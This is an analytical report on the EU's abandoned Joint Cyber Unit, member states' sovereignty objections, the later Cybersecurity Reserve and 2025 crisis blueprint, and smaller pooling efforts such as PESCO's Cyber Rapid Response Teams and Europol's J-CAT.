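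The Council asked for an assessment of ENISA's tasks in light of Article 7. The Dutch government said it would look critically at any task beyond the agency's existing ones. It also wanted to know why a cybersecurity agency should support diplomatic responses to attacks, which are the job of foreign ministries and the EU's diplomatic service.

#### Promises of help that already exist

The treaties already oblige member states to help one another in two situations. Under Article 42(7) TEU, they must aid a member state that suffers armed aggression on its territory. France invoked the article after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and arranged the help with each government separately. Under Article 222 TFEU, they must assist a member state hit by a terrorist attack or a disaster if its political authorities ask, and they coordinate with one another in the Council.

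These articles matter to the governments' case because they leave the decisions with governments. Under both, the affected state asks for help and other governments answer, and under Article 222 they meet in the Council to do so. In a declaration attached to the treaties, governments also kept the right to choose how they meet their own duty under Article 222. A platform in Brussels with a standing plan for mutual assistance would fit poorly with these arrangements unless somebody first worked out which applied when. The Council raised this problem when it asked for reflection on how the EU's cyber crisis arrangements fit with the two articles. It added two reservations. The duty under Article 42(7) does not override the particular security policies of some member states, which protects the neutral ones, and NATO remains the foundation of collective defence for its members.

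This is the weakest part of the legal case, because the two articles are meant for extreme events. An attack that disables five hospitals for two weeks is unlikely to count as armed aggression, and a government might not want to call it a disaster under Article 222. The Commission designed the unit largely for incidents of this moderate severity, for which the treaties contain no specific promise.

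#### The request for a legal basis

Finally, ministers asked for further consideration of a legal basis "throughout the entire process". This is consistent with their insistence that everything be voluntary, because a legal act would fix the limits of the unit's powers, which might shift over time under memoranda of understanding. It would also settle questions that memoranda leave open, such as who pays if a visiting expert destroys patient records, or which country's secrecy law that expert must obey.

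It would also take years. The Commission had proposed the new cybersecurity directive in December 2020, and ten months later the Council and Parliament were still far from finishing it. Governments could support the request whether they wanted a well-founded unit or no unit, so one cannot tell from the conclusions how many held each view.

### The Commission's reply

The Commission had answered much of this case in advance. It wrote in the Recommendation that setting up the unit "should not affect the competencies and powers" of national cybersecurity authorities. Participants would cooperate only as far as their mandates allowed, and assistance would start only at a member state's request. In a footnote, the Commission said that its idea of mutual assistance was consistent with Article 222 TFEU and without prejudice to Article 42(7) TEU. It also promised "co-ownership" with the member states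 in its press release and gave the Council a veto over the launch.

This is a good reply on the legal points, and the Dutch government's assessment of the Recommendation supports it. The government applied the usual tests and was positive about the EU's competence, the choice to act at EU level, and the proportionality of the plan. It welcomed the platform, was glad that the unit would not be a separate body, and had no objection in principle to memoranda. Its one firm reservation was about the crisis plans.

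The reply is less convincing on practice, because other parts of the Recommendation read like instructions. The Commission wrote that member states "should ensure" that they coordinate their efforts in large-scale incidents "through a Joint Cyber Unit". Participants would focus on technical and operational cooperation, "including joint operations", a phrase the Commission did not explain. Channelling a state's response through a platform is legally compatible with respecting its powers, but a national crisis manager who has to report to the platform, wait for its advice and explain any departure from the common plan might still feel that someone else had begun to run the response.

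### Governments on the record

Governments such as France's and Germany's usually defend national control of cyber policy behind closed doors in the Council, and its conclusions don't record which government took which position. The Dutch letter of August 2021 is a rare full statement of one government's view on the Recommendation itself. Most of the other named positions date from February 2021, four months before the Commission published the Recommendation, when 18 governments commented on a draft of the Council's March conclusions. The Council's secretariat collected their comments in one working paper, and several addressed the draft's paragraph on the unit.

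The Netherlands toned down the draft's enthusiasm the most. The draft said ministers "looked forward" to the Commission's proposal, and Dutch officials changed this to "is awaiting". They asked for the unit to have a "clear focus" and added a sentence saying that each member state bears the primary responsibility for its own cybersecurity and its response to incidents, and that the EU adds value by supporting cooperation. The October conclusions contain a very similar sentence. It cannot be credited to the Dutch alone, since other governments may have wanted the same things, but the Dutch position was consistent from February to August.

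Austria commented that the conclusions should not prejudge the outcome of the proposals they mentioned. German officials, apparently commenting on the same paragraph, also thought it "better not to prejudge the outcome". Denmark wanted the Council to respect national powers "within security" in a related plan from the same strategy, under which the EU would support the national centres that watch networks for attacks.

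Two governments were more receptive. Czechia suggested that the Council speak of "deploying" the unit, noting that the Commission had used this word in its strategy. France made the most substantive proposals. It asked the member states and EU institutions to start talks and hold exercises on solidarity and mutual assistance in major incidents. It also wanted the EU to certify incident response companies, so that Europe would have a trusted industry to call on in a severe crisis. France was willing to help its neighbours, but its approach relied on agreements between governments and on vetted private firms, which is close to the thinking behind the later EU Cybersecurity Reserve.

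Dutch officials were among the most careful readers of the plan, even though their own country already ran a small version of it. Since 2020, the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, national cybersecurity centre, prosecutors and police have worked in a joint cell to keep a common picture of cyber threats. The Dutch government therefore accepted the argument about silos, but had doubts about creating such a cell at the European level, where the partners would be agencies and networks instead of colleagues under one government. In the same letter, it predicted that most member states would support the aim of better cooperation and that several would raise the same points about their influence and national security. The October conclusions closely matched this prediction.

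### From accidents to attackers

The Commission had made it easier for member states to invoke national security by changing how it described cyber threats. In the EU's first cybersecurity strategy, from 2013, the Commission and the High Representative listed natural disasters and unintentional mistakes among the causes of incidents, alongside criminals and hostile states. In the introduction to the 2020 strategy, they wrote only about attackers. At the launch of the Joint Cyber Unit, according to Agence Europe, Margaritis Schinas spoke of "a threat to our lives, our societies, our economies".

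A researcher examined this shift by comparing the two cybersecurity strategies, and also the EU's general security strategies of 2015 and 2020, on the premise that officials can treat cybersecurity as a risk or as a threat. Officials who see a risk look for weaknesses in society's own systems and try to make them sturdier against whatever might go wrong, while those who see a threat look for an enemy and prepare to defend against it. The researcher read the documents for signs of each view and counted words that suggest one or the other.

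The word counts changed only slightly. Words such as "defence" became somewhat more frequent, and "deterrence" and "diplomacy", absent in 2013, appeared in 2020. "Prevention" disappeared, while the combined count of words for risk hardly changed. The researcher warned that such counts show a trend at most, and concluded from the closer reading that the EU had added the language of threats while keeping the language of risks.

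The interviews give more detail on the governments' objections. The researcher questioned 13 senior practitioners from the national agencies of four countries and from EU cyber bodies, eleven for about an hour by video and two by email, nearly all in 2021. Ten described the EU's approach as shifting its focus towards attackers. Some worried that this drew attention and money away from ordinary failures and mistakes, which also cause major incidents.

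One interviewee said that some strategic officials resisted a larger EU role because they saw no need for special cyber crisis structures when general ones existed, and that technical staff were reluctant to have more EU involvement in their work. Two other interviewees said that member states often kept their more substantial exchanges of information to regional groups of trusted partners. An official in a national response team expected EU-CyCLONe to help countries that lacked such a function, but to create extra work during a large incident for responders in countries that already had one. The same official thought that a major cyber crisis would always involve national security, and that this was hard to reconcile with an EU task force made up of staff from different member states.

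The interviewee who described the resistance also said that smaller states and those with weaker cyber defences tended to favour EU initiatives more than powerful and well-equipped ones. If that holds generally, the states likely to need help liked the unit best and those likely to provide it liked it least, which is a weak basis for pooling resources. The French comments of February 2021 do not fit this pattern, since France is among the better equipped. The interviews, with thirteen anonymous people from four countries, cannot show how governments as a whole divided, and they covered EU cybersecurity in general, with the unit as one topic among several. They do show that at least some people who handle incidents shared the objections that diplomats raised in the Council.

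The researcher's comparison also helps explain why the legal argument became so prominent. The EU's powers are strongest where cybersecurity resembles product safety or protection of the single market. When the Commission described attacks as the work of hostile states and proposed teams to fight them, it moved into national security, which Article 4(2) TEU reserves for member states. The legal argument gained prominence at the same time, and the interviews make a connection plausible, though they don't prove that one caused the other.

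### Law or command

The dispute was mostly about who would direct operations in practice, rather than about law. In October the Council of the EU changed the steering arrangements but did not say that the Commission had exceeded its powers. The Commission had wanted to convene the working group itself, with one co-chair for all 27 member states. The Council was willing to explore such a group only if every state had adequate representation and the Council gave it political guidance. The group would also be temporary and would bring its suggestions back to the Council.

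The Dutch government raised a practical problem when it asked the Commission whether the unit would bring together member states and EU bodies, or mainly networks such as the CSIRTs Network and agencies such as Europol. The answer determines who signs the memoranda. If a network signs on behalf of its members, a government's experts could be listed in an arrangement that its ministers never agreed to. In her letter, Kaag asks for cooperation on an equal footing and a strong voice for member states throughout the design and launch.

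The CRRTs are the best evidence that law was not the real obstacle. They too send foreign experts into national networks, which raises the same questions about national security, secrecy and liability. Several governments accepted these difficulties, and the Council praised the result. But the participating states run these teams themselves, under a part of the treaties where governments decide and the Commission has little say. The CRRTs' treaty framework may suggest that law mattered, since the Joint Cyber Unit had only a recommendation, but governments valued that framework largely because it left them in charge. They were also ready to consider the unit as a way for the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies to work together, because this would not reduce their control over national teams. Ministers mentioned the idea near the end of the conclusions.

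Better drafting could have met almost every legal objection, but the Commission would still not have had the experts. It needed a design in which the governments that supplied the experts also decided, visibly and from the first meeting, how to use them. The Council did not offer such a design either. It claimed the right to guide the work but left the work itself to be defined later, when the Commission's first deadline, 31 December 2021, was ten weeks away.

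## What happened after October 2021

The plan for a Joint Cyber Unit ended without an announcement. Officials worked on it for the rest of 2021, almost entirely within the civilian community, and the Commission was still pressing for it in March 2022. It then dropped out of official plans, while governments and the Commission moved several of the unit's intended tasks elsewhere. There is strong evidence that nobody built the unit, but little evidence of who decided to stop, or when.

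### The last weeks of 2021

Slovenia, which held the Council presidency until the end of the year, moved quickly. On 20 October, the day after ministers adopted their conclusions, national officials in the Horizontal Working Party on Cyber Issues received and discussed the Council of the EU's *Presidency paper on the way forward* (2021). They discussed it again a week later. The chair then asked the CSIRTs Network, EU-CyCLONe and the NIS Cooperation Group to work out where information was failing to reach those who needed it.

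On 13 December the presidency summarised the results in the Council of the EU's *Exploring the potential of the Joint Cyber Unit* (2021). The two networks had met jointly on 11 November, and the NIS Cooperation Group had met on 25 November. ENISA had organised two workshops. At the first, EU bodies such as Europol and INTCEN explained how they each track threats. At the second, member states described how they had got their own cyber communities to share information, and a common message was that trust had taken time to build.

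None of this affected the unit's design. Six months after the Commission set out the unit's aims, the presidency wrote that officials still needed "more clarity on the objectives". The police, diplomats and armed forces were "not yet fully included", although the unit's main purpose was to connect them with civilian specialists. National officials also wanted EU-level work to concentrate on the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies, which would have required very little of national teams.

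The presidency had some practical ideas for 2022, including a directory of contact points and common templates for assessing incidents. It also suggested reviewing the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange attacks to see what information the communities had not shared with each other. This review would have answered the strongest Dutch objection, that the Commission had designed a remedy before mapping the gaps. It is unclear whether anyone carried it out. The presidency devoted one sentence to operational cooperation, which had been central to the Commission's plan, saying that officials "could start discussing" a possible role for the unit.

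### Missed milestones

The participants were supposed to list Europe's available experts and tools by 31 December 2021. In mid-December, the presidency was still asking for "further efforts" to map gaps in information sharing, which suggests the participants missed this first deadline.

The working group meant to prepare the unit had not met by then either. In its December report, the presidency wrote only that creating a temporary group "could be explored further", and no later meeting is on public record.

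The Commission and the High Representative were next due to send the Council a joint report by 30 June 2022. They do not seem to have published one, and the Council does not appear to have endorsed one. In January 2025 the Polish presidency began checking what had come of recent Council conclusions on cyber policy. The Council of the EU's *Stocktaking exercise on the implementation of recent Council conclusions on cyber issues* (2025) tracked five sets, the oldest from December 2020. It lists no endorsement of the unit, and probably would have if ministers had given one in the second half of 2022. It also omits the October 2021 conclusions on the unit, although they were about ten months newer than the oldest entry.

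Without the endorsement, the third step, and with it the Rapid Reaction teams, could not begin.

The last deadline was 30 June 2025, by which the member states, the Commission and the High Representative were to review the unit and decide on its future, but by then there was no unit to review. On 6 June 2025, the Council adopted a new blueprint for cyber crises, which was meant to replace the Commission's 2017 Recommendation. The blueprint did not mention the 2021 Recommendation.

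Nobody seems to have formally withdrawn the 2021 Recommendation, and since it was not binding, nobody had to. The Commission also stopped citing it where one would expect to find it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Recommendation for an EU Blueprint* (2025) lists the measures relevant to cyber crises that the EU had adopted since 2017. The list includes seven legal acts and non-binding texts such as the 2022 policy on cyber defence, but not the Commission's own plan for the unit.

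The public record is limited because the Council restricts the circulation of many working papers, including the December 2021 report, which was marked "LIMITE". France took over the presidency in January 2022 and was supposed to assess the next steps, and it may have written a paper that stayed internal. Such a paper could show that work continued for longer, and perhaps who ended it. It would be very unlikely to reveal a working unit, because the Council's later crisis plan does not include one.

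### Spring 2022: a fund in place of a unit

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made a large cyberattack on Europe look more likely, which could have revived the unit. When telecommunications ministers met in Nevers on 9 March, Thierry Breton insisted on progress with the unit, according to Agence Europe's *Member States lay out their strategy for raising level of cyber security*. In their joint declaration, the ministers instead backed a new emergency fund for cybersecurity and called for more mutual assistance through existing networks such as the CSIRTs Network.

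France pursued the same approach during its presidency. In May it brought the CSIRTs Network, EU-CyCLONe and the NIS Cooperation Group together in Paris for a week, the first time all three had met, according to *French presidency of the European Union* (2022), a report by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. This improved cooperation, but all three groups belong to the civilian community.

The governments also settled their position on shared responders that spring. On 29 April the French presidency circulated the Council of the EU's *Draft Council conclusions on the development of the European Union's cyber posture* (2022), under which member states should reinforce "the pooling of our incident response" in a large-scale incident, where appropriate and in cooperation with private companies. Ministers approved the final text, the Council of the EU's *Council conclusions on the development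 of the European Union's cyber posture* (2022), on 23 May. It referred instead to "voluntary pooling", which was to build on the work of the Cyber Rapid Response Teams, which the participating governments run themselves.

The drafters also changed the paragraph on the emergency fund. In the April version, the Commission was to "propose and implement" the fund by the end of September 2022. In the May version, it only had to present a proposal by that date, which left governments a say in the design. The Joint Cyber Unit appears in the long opening list of earlier decisions that ministers recalled, but not in the chapter on crisis management.

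Ministers wrote that they were turning to companies because Europe was short of skilled people and private firms could add to what public teams could do. France had suggested using private firms as early as February 2021, so the idea was not just a substitute found after the unit had stalled.

### A reserve of private responders

The Commission proposed the Cyber Solidarity Act on 18 April 2023, more than six months after the date that ministers had set. It met many of the same objections that the unit had faced in October 2021. The European Conservative's *National Security Concerns Stall EU Cybersecurity Power Grab*, citing the Financial Times, reported that 24 of the 27 member states opposed centralising responsibilities under the Act. Governments feared losing control over national security and worried about private companies handling sensitive data. The figure needs some caution because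 The European Conservative is hostile to EU integration and was repeating another newspaper's account of leaked documents. When ministers discussed the reserve in December 2023, their priorities included a stronger role for ENISA and no duplication of existing structures, according to Agence Europe's *Strengthen role of ENISA and avoid duplication with existing structures*.

Governments nevertheless accepted the *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025), which the Parliament and the Council signed in December 2024. The Act created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve of private responders. The Commission has overall responsibility for the reserve and must hand all or part of its day-to-day running to ENISA.

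The reserve works differently from the Rapid Reaction teams. In the invented case of the Slovenian and Portuguese hospitals, the Slovenian hospital cannot apply itself. Slovenia's national response team or crisis authority sends the request, which must describe the damage, the help needed and what Slovenia has already done. A government that has made no effort of its own does not qualify. The Commission or ENISA must answer within 48 hours. The responders then work under an agreement between their company and the Slovenian authority, which the hospital can also sign.

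If Portugal applies at the same time, the officials in charge compare the two requests on:

- the scale and severity of the incident
- the type of organisation affected, with priority for essential ones such as large hospitals
- the likely impact on the country
- the risk that the attack will spread to other countries
- what the government has done to help itself

The Commission's plan for the unit had left this choice between two countries open. The Act settles most of it but has no rule for when two member states rank equally. Its only tie-break favours a member state over an EU institution or a country outside the EU.

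Every agreement must also cover liability, so before work starts, a contract must settle who pays if a visiting expert destroys patient records. A member state can require the responders to hold a security clearance. Companies can be paid to keep staff available, and if no emergency comes, the EU can use that time for exercises or other preventive work.

In 2021 governments resisted a platform that would have coordinated the use of national experts, even though every state could have refused to send its people. Yet three years later they let the Commission and ENISA decide which country gets help first. The later arrangement, however, uses contractors paid by the EU, so no government has to lend its own experts. Requesting help is also voluntary, and the Act repeats that national security remains each member state's sole responsibility.

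A small part of the original idea survives in Article 18, which lets the EU give grants when one member state sends technical help to another. For example, the EU could help pay for Dutch experts to go to Slovenia. But the grants do not create a team or require states to send one, and the experts do not train together beforehand. On the scale of how much a state hands over, the EU as a whole went no further than lending experts on request, mostly hired staff.

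It is still uncertain how quickly help would arrive. The blueprint's target is within 24 hours of a request, but the Act, which is binding, gives the officials 48 hours just to reply.

### The 2025 blueprint

In May 2024 the Council asked the Commission to revise the 2017 blueprint, using "first and foremost existing structures". It also asked that the text be a Council recommendation this time, so that governments would adopt it themselves.

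Through the autumn, Commission officials consulted the civilian networks, national officials, EU bodies and private companies. The Commission, which had itself proposed the Joint Cyber Unit, recorded a consensus on making good use of existing mechanisms "without creating new structures". This ruled out reviving the unit under that name, though it was not a direct verdict on the unit, which the Commission had always insisted was a platform and not a new body.

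One forum for these consultations was the Cyber Crisis Task Force, an informal group of Commission departments and other EU services. At its high-level meetings in July and November 2024, the Commission consulted ENISA, Europol, CERT-EU and the EEAS, the EU bodies that were to have been operational participants in the unit. These bodies now have a place to meet, much as national officials had suggested in December 2021, but the networks of national authorities are not part of the group. Very little is public about what the task force does in an emergency.

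Governments strengthened the Commission's draft wording on member states' responsibility for cyber crises, the point that had mattered to them in 2021. The February 2025 draft gave member states "a primary responsibility" for managing "national cyber crises". The version that the Council of the EU adopted in June gives them "the primary responsibility" for incidents and cyber crises in general. Under the Council's definition, a crisis can extend to the whole EU.

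Most of the new work concerns procedure. Within a year, the two civilian networks and other main bodies were to draw up diagrams showing who informs whom and who decides what. The Commission was to draw up a yearly programme of exercises. The Council also wanted ENISA to test the whole blueprint, including the political level, during the next Cyber Europe, the EU's large cyber exercise. The Commission must review the blueprint with the member states at least every four years, so the first review is due by 2029.

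### Where the unit's tasks went

The table pairs the main tasks in the Commission's 2021 plan with the arrangements that now come closest to them, and shows what was still missing when the Council adopted the blueprint.

| Task planned for the unit | Closest later arrangement | Still missing in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid Reaction teams | Cybersecurity Reserve (private responders); grants for states that help one another | EU-organised teams of national experts |
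| List of experts and tools | CERT-EU's inventory of expertise, for attacks on EU institutions; EU-CyCLONe's contact list of crisis officials | An EU-wide list of national experts |
| EU crisis response plan | National plans required by the 2022 directive; the 2025 blueprint | Binding force at EU level; a common severity scale, due by mid-2027 |
| Joint situation report | ENISA's technical report, prepared with Europol and CERT-EU; separate reports from EU-CyCLONe and INTCEN | One report from all four communities |
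| Secure channels | A survey of existing tools | A common set of tools, due by the end of 2027 |
| Agreements with private firms | Contracts under the reserve; ENISA's partnership programme | A settled place for firms in crisis meetings |
| Link to the military | Separate networks for military response teams and cyber commanders | Agreed procedures between them and the civilian networks |

National crisis plans came closest to what the Commission had wanted. The Dutch government had objected to making them compulsory in 2021, but the 2022 NIS2 directive requires them. Each government still controls how much others learn about its plan, because EU-CyCLONe discusses the relevant parts only if that government asks.

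Work on secure communication channels has been slow, although nobody opposed it. The Commission asked for the channels in June 2021. In May 2022 ministers asked for a survey of existing tools by the end of that year, and it was available in 2023. Under the blueprint, the Commission has until the end of 2026 to propose a common set of tools, and the Council, the Commission, the High Representative and the two networks have until the end of 2027 to agree on it. The 2027 deadline is four and a half years after the unit was meant to be complete.

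The defence community made separate plans. In November 2022 the Commission and the High Representative jointly published *EU Policy on Cyber Defence*. It gave roles to a network of military response teams and a conference of national cyber commanders, and proposed an EU Cyber Defence Coordination Centre. The centre would first work to improve awareness of threats, especially those to the EU's military missions. Officials were still working on its concept and roadmap in January 2025. Where civilians and soldiers respond to the same emergency, the Council of the EU invites an affected state to inform EU-CyCLONe if it uses military responders, provided the state supplying them agrees.

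Funding and new laws advanced the parts of the plan that fell within the civilian community. Progress was weakest where communities had to work together, which was the gap the Commission had wanted the unit to close. In 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found the same weakness in its biennial report on the state of cybersecurity. It concluded that the EU still lacked a common, complete and timely picture of a crisis, according to InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026), a Greek account of the findings. National response teams scored 54.76 out of 100 for maturity, well below the overall index of 71.53, with considerable variation between countries. ENISA wanted everyone involved to adopt the 2025 blueprint and improve information sharing, as TRT Haber's *AB'ye yönelik siber tehdit seviyesi yüksek kalmaya devam ediyor* reported in Turkish.

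These findings weaken the argument that the existing networks only needed time. They do not prove that the unit would have done better, because it would have relied on the same national teams and the same willingness to share.

### The 2026 proposals

In January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act, the law that sets ENISA's tasks. The revision, often called CSA2, would strengthen ENISA's operational role and help keep risky foreign suppliers out of critical networks. Unlike the 2021 plan, it is a proposal for binding law, so governments can amend its text and do not have to rely on the Commission's assurances.

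In 2024, governments had asked the Commission for a clearly defined mandate for ENISA, a stronger advisory role and perhaps fewer tasks outside its core mission. They had also asked the Commission to examine and further strengthen the agency's support for operational cooperation, "taking into account Member States' competences". The Council of the EU included both requests in its 2025 stocktaking. A bigger role for ENISA was therefore partly the governments' own wish, as long as the agency supported national teams and did not direct them.

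The public argument in 2026 was mostly about China. One clause of the bill would have let the EU designate a whole country as a cybersecurity threat, which could have shut out that country's suppliers. Beijing called this protectionism and threatened to respond. The Dutch government, in its comments on the bill, wanted the EU to consider possible retaliation and its consequences. Member states had the clause removed in late November, according to the Armenian report *ԵՄ-ն հրաժարվում է Չինաստանին կիբերսպառնալիք անվանելուց* (mitk.am, 2026). Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal MEP working on the law, called the decision unacceptable.

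According to Clubic's French report *L’UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber*, the rest of the reform stayed in place and officials would assess risky suppliers case by case. Neither report covers ENISA's role, so it is hard to tell how far governments have accepted or changed that part. The revision was still a draft at the end of November 2026.

A decision on a related law gives a better idea of how governments view central arrangements. The Commission had proposed a single EU entry point where companies would report cyber incidents, instead of reporting the same attack to several authorities. Ministers agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They replaced the single entry point with a national one in each member state, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise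 privacy concerns* reported. An EU-level information point and more uniform notification rules would connect the national entry points. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* adds that the Council wants clearer arrangements for cross-border incidents.

This version would still make reporting simpler for a company, which could report once, in its own country. But the first report of an attack would go to a national authority, and the EU would depend on that authority to pass it on. The Parliament had not yet agreed its own position when ministers adopted theirs, and negotiations between the two could not start until it did.

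## The case for pooling in smaller groups

The Commission and the governments were arguing about a platform for all 27 member states and all four cyber communities. A third view is that pooling works when a few willing states, or members of one profession, start together. Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), the EU's framework for joint defence projects, follows this idea. EU Cyber Direct's *Cyber-related PESCO projects* describes it as a way for "willing and able" member states to develop defence capabilities together.

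A group of six states needs only six governments to agree, so a hesitant seventh cannot delay it. The governments that supply the experts also decide how to use them, which removes most of the objection ministers raised in October 2021. People who work together regularly come to trust one another, and if the group does something useful, other states may want to join. European governments have tried this with incident responders, detectives and military cyber staff, with uneven results.

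### The Lithuanian-led response teams

Lithuania proposed shared rapid response teams in 2017. In June 2018 its defence minister, Raimundas Karoblis, announced that nine states had agreed to join, according to Shephard Media's *EU states to form 'rapid response' cyber force* (2018). Six defence ministers, from Lithuania, Estonia, Croatia, Poland, the Netherlands and Romania, signed the founding memorandum in Zagreb on 4 March 2020. Finland, France and Spain had been on the 2018 list but took part only as observers, and were still not full members in October 2025.

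The Cyber Rapid Response Teams (CRRTs) had a memorandum more than a year before the Commission proposed similar memorandums for the Joint Cyber Unit. It covers the teams' legal status, the members' roles and the procedures for working in another country's jurisdiction, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence. The ministers signed it themselves, so no EU network had committed their experts on their behalf. In May 2021 the teams became the first PESCO project to reach full operational capability, meaning they were ready to carry out all their tasks.

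Each member assigns experts to the pool for 12 months. The experts may be civilians or soldiers and specialise in fields such as incident response or forensics, the study of traces intruders leave. Lithuania is responsible for developing the project, while a "Rotating Participant" runs operations for a year at a time. Romania did so in 2022 and Croatia in 2023. The first multinational team, in 2020, had 6 to 8 experts from four countries. According to PESCO's *Cyber Rapid Response Teams and Mutual Assistance in Cyber Security (CRRT)* (2025), the team had grown to 20 to 22 experts by October 2025, and the project had grown from six members to 12 with the addition of Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, Latvia and Slovenia.

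A government or EU body that wants help sends a request. The CRRT Council, where every participating state has a seat, decides whether to activate the team, and the members then decide how many experts to send and with what skills. It is unclear whether a single member can block a deployment. Members evidently don't have to join every deployment, because eight states sent people to Moldova in October 2024, when the project had at least eleven members. LRT's *Lithuanian-led EU cyber response force enters rotation* (2020) reported that the teams promised to respond within 72 hours of a request.

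Some of the sharing took longer than officials suggested. In February 2022 the European Defence Agency said the teams were equipped with jointly developed tools. More than three years later, PESCO wrote that the teams were using tools owned by individual states while a group of companies developed a common set.

### What the teams have done

PESCO's 2025 leaflet lists five deployments. The table adds Ukraine and a 2026 mission to Armenia.

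| Date | Place | Work |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Ukraine | Council activated the team two days before the invasion; members postponed the visit and planned remote support |
| November 2022 | Moldova | Vulnerability assessment, partly on site and partly remote |
| March 2023 | EU military training mission in Mozambique | Vulnerability assessment |
| May 2024 | Moldova | Vulnerability assessment |
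| June 2024 | Lithuania, European Parliament elections | Search for intruders, check of infrastructure for weak points, standby for incidents |
| October 2024 | Moldova, presidential election and referendum on joining the EU | Tests of government services and hardware, monitoring during the vote |
| June 2026 | Armenia, parliamentary election | Work on government networks, monitoring during the vote |

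In October 2024, two teams of experts carried out a vulnerability assessment and a penetration test in Moldova after its government IT and cybersecurity service asked for help, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence's *EU Cyber Rapid Response Team concludes deployment in support of Moldova's cybersecurity* (2024). In a vulnerability assessment, experts look for weak points such as outdated software before an attacker finds them. In a penetration test, they try to break in with the owner's permission. Each team had its own tasks, and both first had to learn how the Moldovan systems were built.

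The mission to Armenia was larger still. Armenia's information security agency requested it and eight states sent experts, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *EU Cyber Rapid Response Team concludes deployment* (2026). The EU had also announced a Hybrid Rapid Response Team for the same election, according to Azatutyun's *EU To Send Hybrid Rapid Response Team To Armenia Ahead Of Elections*, but that is a separate arrangement for countering foreign interference.

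In Lithuania, seven experts from Belgium, Croatia, Estonia, the Netherlands and Poland worked alongside the national cybersecurity centre, according to L24's *Cyber Rapid Response Team assisted in keeping Lithuania's cyberspace safe*. The mission also tested the procedure for requesting help. It is the only deployment on the list to an EU member state, and that state leads the project.

The group has grown from six governments to twelve without any power to force them to cooperate, and their experts have worked inside the networks of three other countries and an EU military mission. That is more than the Joint Cyber Unit ever did. But except in Ukraine, the missions whose tasks are public were preventive. For elections, which have fixed dates, the members could choose people and agree on the work weeks ahead. PESCO reports that the teams have "successfully reacted to cyber incidents" but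 does not identify any. The deployments are therefore weak evidence of how the teams would perform if ransomware shut down a country's hospitals overnight, as in Ireland in 2021, which was the kind of emergency the Commission had in mind.

The CRRTs are formally a standing joint team, the fourth step on the five-step scale. In practice, members decide on each mission separately and choose whether to send anyone, much as they would when lending staff. The standing arrangement helps them prepare, since the experts exercise together and the governments have already agreed on the legal terms.

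A comparison of similar missions suggests that this preparation matters. *Cybersecurity Support Deployments* (Schuetze and Daukšienė, 2023) examines 16 cases in which governments sent cyber experts or equipment to another country, and finds signs that many grew out of long-standing partnerships. Officials needed to trust one another to arrange a mission, as did the technicians who carried it out. The paper recommends joint teams as one way to build this trust before or during a deployment. However, its cases come from public information, and governments usually give details of a mission only afterwards, if at all, so failed missions and requests that a host turned down are probably missing.

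### Too late for Ukraine?

The teams were late for their first real test, in Ukraine. Russia began destructive cyberattacks there in mid-January 2022. Around the start of that year's rotation, Lithuania's vice-minister of defence, Margiris Abukevičius, suggested using the CRRTs to support Ukraine. The CRRT Council confirmed the activation on 22 February. Tech Monitor reported that the experts were due to arrive on 24 February, the day Russia invaded. The participating states postponed the visit, and a Lithuanian spokesperson said the experts would help remotely.

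The teams were due to arrive two days after the Council's decision, within the promised 72 hours, so they could mobilise quickly. Most of the delay came earlier, as more than five weeks passed between the first destructive attacks and the activation. It is not clear when Ukraine sent its request, so some of that time may have passed before it did.

The United States had moved sooner. *Before the Invasion* (2022), by the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, reports that a team from the force was already in Ukraine in mid-January and helped to analyse the attacks as they happened. The comparison shows the value of arriving before the attack, though it is a little unfair, because the American force answers to one government and had been sending teams abroad since 2018, while the CRRTs had never deployed.

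The timing mattered all the more because Ukraine wanted help finding weak points in its key networks, which is most useful while there is still time to fix them. Schuetze and Daukšienė note that its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, had told EU leaders that Ukraine would welcome experts to evaluate those networks' vulnerabilities. By the day of the invasion, the security company ESET had found data-destroying software on what it thought were hundreds of Ukrainian machines.

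Outside experts disagreed about how much the team could have achieved if it had arrived. Greg Austin of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, told Tech Monitor that its help "really won't be that significant", because a country needs ten or twenty years to build its cyber defences. Chris Morgan of the security company Digital Shadows thought that good advice early in an incident could clearly reduce the damage. Both may be right, since advice can limit the damage from one incident without making a whole country secure.

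PESCO's accounts differ on what happened next. Its 2025 leaflet does not list Ukraine among the deployments, but elsewhere PESCO credits the project with supporting Ukraine. The project most likely gave some modest remote help. The activation came too late for the job Ukraine had asked for, but the invasion would have kept out any visiting civilian team, including one from a Joint Cyber Unit.

### Detectives in one office

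Police forces have pooled more successfully than anyone else. On 1 September 2014 they launched the Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce (J-CAT) at Europol's headquarters in The Hague. *Innovations in International Cooperation to Counter Cybercrime* (Reitano, Oerting and Hunter, 2015) describes how detectives worked before that. One force would contact another for information or to compare leads, or investigators would meet for a day or two. Several months might then pass before anyone checked on progress, while the criminals changed their tools and partners.

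J-CAT's founders decided that investigating online crime required a shared office. Each participating force had to move a liaison officer, a detective who represents it abroad, to The Hague. The officers sit near one another in a secure space and can search their own countries' files. If a Dutch officer has the address of a suspicious server, a German colleague can check it against German cases the same day.

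Europol's 2022 leaflet, *Fighting cybercrime in Europe and beyond*, sets out how the taskforce chooses cases. Members propose investigations, and the taskforce selects the most relevant. The country that proposed the case then leads the officers as they pool what they know and draw up a plan. Before any raids, the officers consult prosecutors and judges where necessary and agree who will do what. A board with at least one senior officer from each agency sets the direction, and its members elect the country that chairs it. The existing members unanimously accepted Norway and Switzerland, which joined in 2018, according to Riehle's *Norway and Switzerland Join J-CAT* (2018).

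One early case involved a man in Romania suspected of abusing his young daughter and posting the images online. An American child protection centre received a report and passed it to a US liaison office at Europol. J-CAT checked the information against its members' data and sent a file to the Romanian police, who arrested the man and brought the child to safety. Differences between national laws on storing data caused trouble at first.

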